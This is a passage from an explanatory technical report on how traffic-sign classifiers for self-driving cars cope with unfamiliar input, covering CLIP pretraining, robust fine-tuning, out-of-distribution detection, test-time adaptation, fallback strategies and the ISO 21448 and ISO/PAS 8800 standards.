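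The dataset also has fewer distinct images than its total of 1,267,558 suggests, because about 293,000 are altered copies of others, made under rules meant to preserve each sign's meaning. Zhao and colleagues kept each image and its copies in the same part of the data, so no copy of a test image appears in training. But they split the data by image rather than by physical sign, so one video frame of a sign could be in the training set and another in the test set. The German benchmark's designers had prevented this. Such overlap could inflate the ordinary test scores, but tests that leave out a whole dataset and region largely avoid the problem.

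The design of the image encoder does not explain CLIP's lead. In the benchmark, a vision transformer of the same design, ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet, averaged 88.6% on the left-out targets and scored 85.5% in Poland, far below CLIP. The two models also differed in their fine-tuning settings and use of text, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

Training on images with text does not seem to be enough either. BLIP, which was also trained this way, scored 86.2% in Poland, the same as ConvNeXt. LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, scored 95.7%. In Turkey, CLIP and LLaVA again scored well above the other models. This suggests that something in CLIP's pretraining helped with these signs.

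CLIP's web images may already have included many Polish and Turkish signs. Zhao and colleagues removed the target regions from fine-tuning but not from pretraining, and they acknowledge that their results do not isolate the cause of CLIP's advantage. The source of the useful images makes no difference to a carmaker selling cars in Poland, but if they came from pretraining, the Polish result may be too optimistic for conditions that are rare on the web, such as a new sign design or an unusual roadworks layout.

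### Broad fine-tuning data can matter more than CLIP

CLIP's advantage was larger in an earlier test with less varied fine-tuning data. In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one Chinese and one Slovenian dataset and tested them on eight others, using 46 common categories. ResNet-50 averaged 51.9% and fine-tuned CLIP averaged 72.3%, a gap of 20 points, compared with 4.5 on TS-1M.

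The table compares these results with those on TS-1M, where the training data came from many more countries.

| Test signs | ResNet-50, two datasets | CLIP, two datasets | ResNet-50, TS-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60.0% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Turkey | 33.1% | 67.6% | 90.2% |
| United States | 21.2% | 50.9% | 90.7% |

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on TS-1M improved performance far more than replacing it with CLIP, even though none of the TS-1M training images came from the test region. The two studies used different categories and training settings, so the exact gains are uncertain. But the gains differ greatly, and TS-1M has almost ten times as many categories, which should make its task harder. So a carmaker with images from only two countries would probably gain more by collecting images from other countries than by replacing its network.

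### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Researchers have tested how pretraining data affects robustness by training new versions of CLIP on selected images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concludes that most of CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution. It finds that the number of images, the use of language and the loss function have little or no effect.

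Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP recognises drawings and paintings because its training data contained them. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, most of them as photographs or artistic renditions, and used them to train classifiers that sorted a collection of about 200 million. They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images each:

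| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. By analogy, web pretraining may help with foreign signs mainly to the extent that the pretraining data includes them. Testing this would require a version of CLIP trained without any Polish signs.

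Varied training data still helps with types of image that are missing from it. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on different mixtures of image styles and tested it on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% after also adding sketches of the tested objects. Adding the other styles alone therefore produced a little over 40% of the gain achieved when sketches were included.

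Partial coverage can even reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to the varied mixture, accuracy on sketches of other objects fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects that had appeared as sketches in training. Similarly, if all the night images in a driving dataset showed speed limits, a network might learn to classify every sign at night as a speed limit.

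Kempf and colleagues found that more varied data also made ordinary classifiers more robust, but CLIP was still more robust than they were. This is some evidence that the way CLIP learns also contributes to its robustness, contrary to the stronger conclusion of the 2022 study.

More varied pretraining can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two vision transformers of the same design on Waterbirds by ERM with balanced batches. Worst-group accuracy was 76.3% after pretraining on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and 88.5% after pretraining on 14 million in almost 22,000 classes. Group DRO reached 87.0% with the smaller pretraining set, so switching to the larger set helped about as much as switching from ERM to group DRO. Group DRO with the larger set reached 92.6%. No form of pretraining was best on every dataset. On satellite images and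 tissue slides, the best starting point for ERM was often a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

### Why fine-tuning can erode robustness

Fine-tuning adapts a network to the images in its new training set, but can make it worse at handling other images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens even when the pretrained features are perfect.

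Suppose the correct score for an image is a + b, where a and b are two properties of the image. The pretrained network computes a + b, and a new last layer multiplies the result by a weight v, which starts at 0. Property b appears only at night, so it is 0 in every daytime training image.

- If only the last layer trains, v rises to 1. The score is then correct by day and by night.
- If all the weights train together in very small steps, v and the weight on a both rise until their product is 1. This happens when v is 0.79 and the weight on a is 1.27. The weight on b stays at 1, because images without b give training no reason to change it. The score is now 1.27 × 0.79 × a + 0.79 × b, or a + 0.79b, which is right by day but too low at night.

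The remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning starts, so nothing has to change. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten tests of distribution shift:

| What trains | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
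| Last layer, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network improved OOD accuracy by almost 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning, for about the same amount of computation. The proof covers only simple linear networks with good pretrained features, but measurements on a ResNet-50 are consistent with it. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of new ones, though only by about 13%. The features changed far less when the last layer was trained first.

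Training only the last layer is unlikely to be enough for traffic signs. In the *TSCLIP* tests, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 19.6% without fine-tuning to 22.2%, while fine-tuning all the weights gave 72.3%. This may be because the last layer had too little training, or because CLIP's original features lack the details that distinguish one sign from another. Kumar and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning can do better than training only the last layer when the pretrained features are poor.

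A good last layer does not prevent all of the damage from fine-tuning. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, starting with a last layer built from text. Fine-tuning all the weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original network with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

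new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With α = 0.5, the original and fine-tuned weights are averaged equally, so a weight that fine-tuning raised from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.50. The averaged network scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, better than both of the networks it came from, and it runs as fast as either. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and seems to stay in a region where the weights in between also give low error. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a useless network.

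Averaging also makes the result less dependent on training settings that an engineer cannot choose well from ordinary test scores. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, switching between two learning rates changed accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted images.

For traffic signs, the gains from averaging weights are smaller. In the *TSCLIP* tests, WiSE-FT raised fine-tuned CLIP's average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.4%, but accuracy fell on Turkish and Belgian signs. Zhao and colleagues raised the average to 77.0% by blending in some of the original weights after every pass through the training data and adding descriptions of the signs. When they fine-tuned on Russian and American signs instead, the same method gained only 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

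### Sensitivity to the wording of descriptions

Because CLIP's last layer comes from text, changing the text changes the classifier. On TS-1M, CLIP without fine-tuning classified 6.6% of images correctly when the text gave only the name of each sign. Adding the sign's usual surroundings and the traffic rule to the text raised this to 9.7%, which is still far too low to be useful.

CLIP scored 95.5% after fine-tuning on names alone. When Zhao and colleagues added the surroundings and rules only at test time, its accuracy fell to 67.4%, although the images were the same and the descriptions contained more information. The new wording was a distribution shift in the text instead of the images. When they used the full descriptions in both fine-tuning and testing, CLIP scored 95.8% and LLaVA 97.0%. An engineer who improves the descriptions therefore has to fine-tune and test the model again.

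### The cost of running these models in a car

CLIP is affordable to run compared with models that generate text. Zhao and colleagues measured speed on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card:

| Model | Weights | Sign images per second |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 434 |
| ConvNeXt | 50 million | 254 |
| CLIP | 150 million | 294 |
| BLIP | 224 million | 122 |
| LLaVA | 7.1 billion | 8 |
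| BLIP-2 | 3.8 billion | 4 |

Suppose a camera records 30 frames per second and each frame contains three signs. Classifying all 90 sign images each second would take about a third of the card's capacity with CLIP, but more than 11 of these cards with LLaVA. A car's computer may be much slower than this card and must also detect vehicles and people, so these figures are useful for comparing models but not for predicting their speed in a car. A car could run LLaVA less often, such as once per new sign, but it would then lose the benefit of combining several views.

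Zhao and colleagues also tried the models on a test vehicle along a 1.4-kilometre route through a university campus. CLIP identified the signs, LLaVA wrote out the corresponding traffic rules, and the software placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map. The test shows that the parts can work together, but 34 signs on one campus are too few to measure reliability.

One way to avoid running the large model in the car is to use it only during training, as LAMDA does with its descriptions of signs. Another is to have a large model suggest labels for rare signs in recorded video, which people then check before a smaller network trains on them. Both approaches can pass the large model's mistakes on to the smaller one.

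## What can a vehicle do when it meets unfamiliar input?

Even a network trained on signs from many countries will eventually receive an image unlike anything in its training data. Software in the car can flag the unfamiliar image, adjust the network to the new conditions, rely on another sensor, hand the decision to a person, or make the car drive more cautiously. These safeguards act after training, so they also work with a network trained by ordinary ERM.

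### Scores, false alarms and misses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is based on the classifier's highest class probability, where a lower probability means a less familiar image. If the alarm is set to go off below 50%, a sign read as "50" with a probability of 97% passes, and one read with 41% raises an alarm.

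Another common score measures distance from the training images. Just before its last layer, the network has turned the image into a list of features z. Engineers store the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. The Mahalanobis distance, squared, is then

M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

With only one feature, this score is the square of how many standard deviations the value is from the nearest class average. If that average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9.

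A detector can raise a false alarm on a familiar image or miss an unfamiliar one. Engineers can set the false-alarm rate by ranking each new score against scores from held-out familiar images, as *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes. This bounds the false-alarm rate only while familiar images keep coming from the same distribution, and it does not limit misses.

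A detector of unfamiliar input can have a low false-alarm rate per frame and still raise far too many false alarms for use in a car. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 0.1% per frame gives 108 false alarms an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those, it also raises about 10 correct alarms an hour, so only about 8% of all alarms are correct.

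Requiring several alarms in a row removes isolated errors, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If the 108 alarms come in runs of 30, the car still has 3.6 false episodes an hour. Waiting for 15 consecutive alarms also takes half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

### Detection tests on driving images

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes, which contains no bad weather, and tested whether the network's features could reveal unfamiliar images. They averaged the features over each image and measured the distance from that average to the average for the 50th-closest training image. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing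 gives 50%.

The distance score reached 99.9% on the bad-weather images of ACDC and 85.1% on Cityscapes images with artificial fog. Averaging the uncertainty of every pixel scored only 29.5% and 44.9% on ACDC for two networks. Both figures are worse than guessing, so the networks were usually less uncertain in bad weather than in good weather.

The 99.9% score probably overstates how well the method detects weather, because the ACDC images also come from different roads and a different camera. The method scored just as high on A2D2, a driving dataset that Schmidt and colleagues include as a minor shift. If it raises an alarm for every new camera, its alarms are a poor guide to danger.

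The artificial fog avoids this problem because only the fog changes. In this fog, the table shows the segmentation score (mIoU) of one network and the results for a similar detector, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the features.

| Visibility | AUROC | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 metres | 67.8% | 75.8 |
| 300 metres | 87.2% | 73.6 |
| 150 metres | 98.5% | 68.5 |

The detector often missed light fog, but light fog also did the least harm.

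### What detectors miss

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence scores cannot be adjusted to detect unfamiliar input reliably. A model's confidence is low when it cannot decide between known classes, which often happens with familiar but ambiguous images. Its confidence can be high for an unfamiliar object that shares the features that separate those classes. Across 14 ImageNet models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

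Distance scores depend on the features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Similarly, a sign classifier may have no feature for a small lorry symbol that limits a speed restriction to heavy vehicles.

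Training the network on examples of unfamiliar objects improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by over 10%. Performance improved slowly as models got larger. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not completely separate the two.

This objection is strongest for new types of object. Thick fog, by contrast, changes the whole image, and the Cityscapes test shows that a detector can find it. A car also does not need an alarm for everything new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They cite a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should keep working under black ones.

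Knowledge about signs can help a vehicle detect unfamiliar input. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) add weighted rules, such as that a stop sign is a red octagon. Separate networks identify the colour and shape, and a broken rule raises the out-of-distribution score, so a blue stop sign looks suspicious even if the main classifier is confident. However, the colour and shape networks also have limited training data and may fail under unusual street lighting.

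Confidence checks can also fail for object detectors, because a missed object may leave no box and so no confidence score to check (*TRIM*, 2026). A monitor then has to use the network's internal activity or other sensors.

### SafeML II and the German signs

SafeML compares a group of recent images with the training data instead of judging each image alone. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, adapted it to images as SafeML II and tried it on GTSRB:

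1. Before use, store the distribution of pixel values in the training images of each sign type.
2. On the road, collect a buffer of images, here 15, and let the classifier label them.
3. Measure the distance between the buffer's pixel values and those stored for the predicted type. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, introduced earlier with adversarial training.
4. Resample the data 1,000 times to check whether chance could explain the distance, and discard distances that fail this check.
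5. Accept the classifier's answer if the match is good, collect more data if it is slightly too poor, and ask a human if it is very poor.

The classifier correctly classified 97.97% of the test images, including 435 of the 450 images of the 60 km/h sign. Aslansefat and colleagues used the distances to estimate, without labels, its accuracy on five safety-critical sign types. The Wasserstein estimate was the closest to the true accuracy for three of them.

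This is weak evidence about distribution shift, because the "new" images were the benchmark's ordinary test set. The experiment also didn't include a human takeover. Aslansefat and colleagues only propose that step, and their proposal assumes that the driver has enough time. They acknowledge that the buffer can delay the response to a sudden change.

Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, found a correlation between statistical distance and accuracy on objects cut from real driving images. Their version was too slow to use in a moving car, and they had not yet set a threshold for an alarm.

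In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) connected SafeML to a simulated convoy of cars. When SafeML flagged a sign image, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, and the car fell back to adaptive cruise control. SafeML flagged misread signs but occasionally missed one, and it also flagged some signs that the classifier had read correctly.

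The test compares single images with all the training images of a sign type. One photograph has one level of lighting, so its pixel values will usually vary less than those of the whole collection, and the test might reject many ordinary images. The published examples are mostly misread signs, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

### Adapting the network during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts the network to the images it receives in use, without labels. The mildest form updates the normalisation statistics. Many networks normalise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, using values stored during training. For example, a feature might have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 by day, but an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 at night. A value of 6 is above average at night, yet the daytime statistics convert it to −1 until they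 are replaced with night-time statistics, which convert it to +1.

A stronger form also adjusts some weights to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is low when the network is confident. With two classes, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40%, and 0.33 for 90% and 10%.

Dequan Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Tent*, which adjusts only the scale and offset of each normalised feature. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe corruptions, fresh normalisation statistics produced most of the gain, cutting the error from 40.8% to 17.3%. Adding entropy minimisation lowered it to 14.3%.

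Entropy is calculated without the correct label, so if the network gives a dark 50 sign a 60% probability of being an 80, adaptation can raise that to 90%. A network that labels every image "80" with full confidence has zero entropy. Updating the statistics from recent frames can also mislead the network, because if the buffer is filled with frames of one lorry, the statistics reflect the lorry more than the weather.

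Such errors can build up over a long drive. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Qin Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images ten times. Its average score was 56.7 without adaptation and 52.3 with Tent, whose score fell over the rounds. Their method, which learns from a slowly changing average of the network and regularly resets some weights to their original values, reached 58.6. This gain of about 2 points is small compared with the risk of changing a network that engineers have already tested, so a carmaker has reason to limit adaptation or do it away from the road.

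### Robust imitative planning

Unfamiliar scenes affect how a vehicle chooses its path as well as how it interprets images. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models to imitate an expert driver. Each model estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a proposed path, and large disagreement between the estimates suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

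The worst-case version of the planner ranks each path by the lowest score any model gives it. Suppose three models give one path scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another path 6, 6 and 5. The first path has the higher average, but the planner picks the second because no model rates it as dangerous.

The models were trained in one simulated town, then drove in places with features that the town lacked. On unusual turns, the worst-case planner completed 87% of the runs without an infraction, compared with 74% for the best earlier methods. On roundabouts, it completed only 42%, although this was still better than the 20% for the best earlier methods.

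In an adaptive version, the car asked an expert when disagreement was high and learned from the answer. Success rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which is always available, whereas a human driver may be distracted. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many examples and can forget what it has learned.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for such estimates because an ensemble requires several trained models, as *Mimir* (2025) notes. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many candidate paths and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains several small output networks that share one encoder, and uses their disagreement to decide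 when to ask for advice. Agreement does not prove safety, however, because models trained on the same data can all rely on the same spurious feature.

### Other sensors, people and stopping

Radar and lidar can detect a vehicle that glare hides from the camera, and a map can supply a speed limit when snow covers the sign. If the camera and lidar each miss one object in 100, and their errors are independent, both miss one object in 10,000. But if smoke blinds both in one scene in 1,000, they fail together at least ten times as often. Maps also have gaps, especially at new roadworks.

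A remote operator can interpret a strange scene, but has to receive the images and understand them first. If this takes four seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in the meantime. False alarms also take up operators' time. If 1,000 cars each raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, and each alarm takes a minute to resolve, 60 operators must be at work at all times.

Slowing down gains time and has fewer drawbacks than stopping. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 64 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 23 metres from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. How readily it should brake depends on how bad a missed object is relative to a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues propose a setting λ, the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability p of being real, ignoring it has an expected loss of λp and keeping it has an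 expected loss of 1 − p. The detector should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 10% for λ = 9. The rule needs an accurate estimate of p, and that estimate may fail in new weather.

Stopping can be dangerous, because a stationary car can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance. If each unnecessary stop had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious crash, a car that made 3.6 such stops an hour at an average speed of 30 mph would have a serious crash from these stops alone about every 830,000 miles. That is more often than the one per million miles assumed for human drivers in the earlier fleet example. The car should therefore respond to a mild alarm with a small adjustment, such as a longer following distance, and look for a safe place before it stops.

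### Operating limits and the ISO documents

A maker can also declare in advance where and when the system may drive. This operational design domain might exclude snow, night or freeways, and the car can check many of these limits with a map, clock or weather report, without relying on its sign classifier. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways was one such restriction.

A vehicle can meet unfamiliar images even within its operating domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but a rare European sign is inside it and may still appear too seldom in the training data for the network to learn it.

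ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in car electronics, does not deal well with unfamiliar input, because a network can misread a sign even when no part is broken. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise from inadequate specification or performance. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release.

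ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, applies this thinking to machine learning. Under it, makers should derive dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements, check the data for gaps and errors, and argue from evidence that the AI component is safe enough. Neither document can list unknown hazards. To show with 95% confidence that such hazards cause fewer than one dangerous event per million miles, a maker needs about three million miles without such an event, and those miles are weaker evidence once the software changes.
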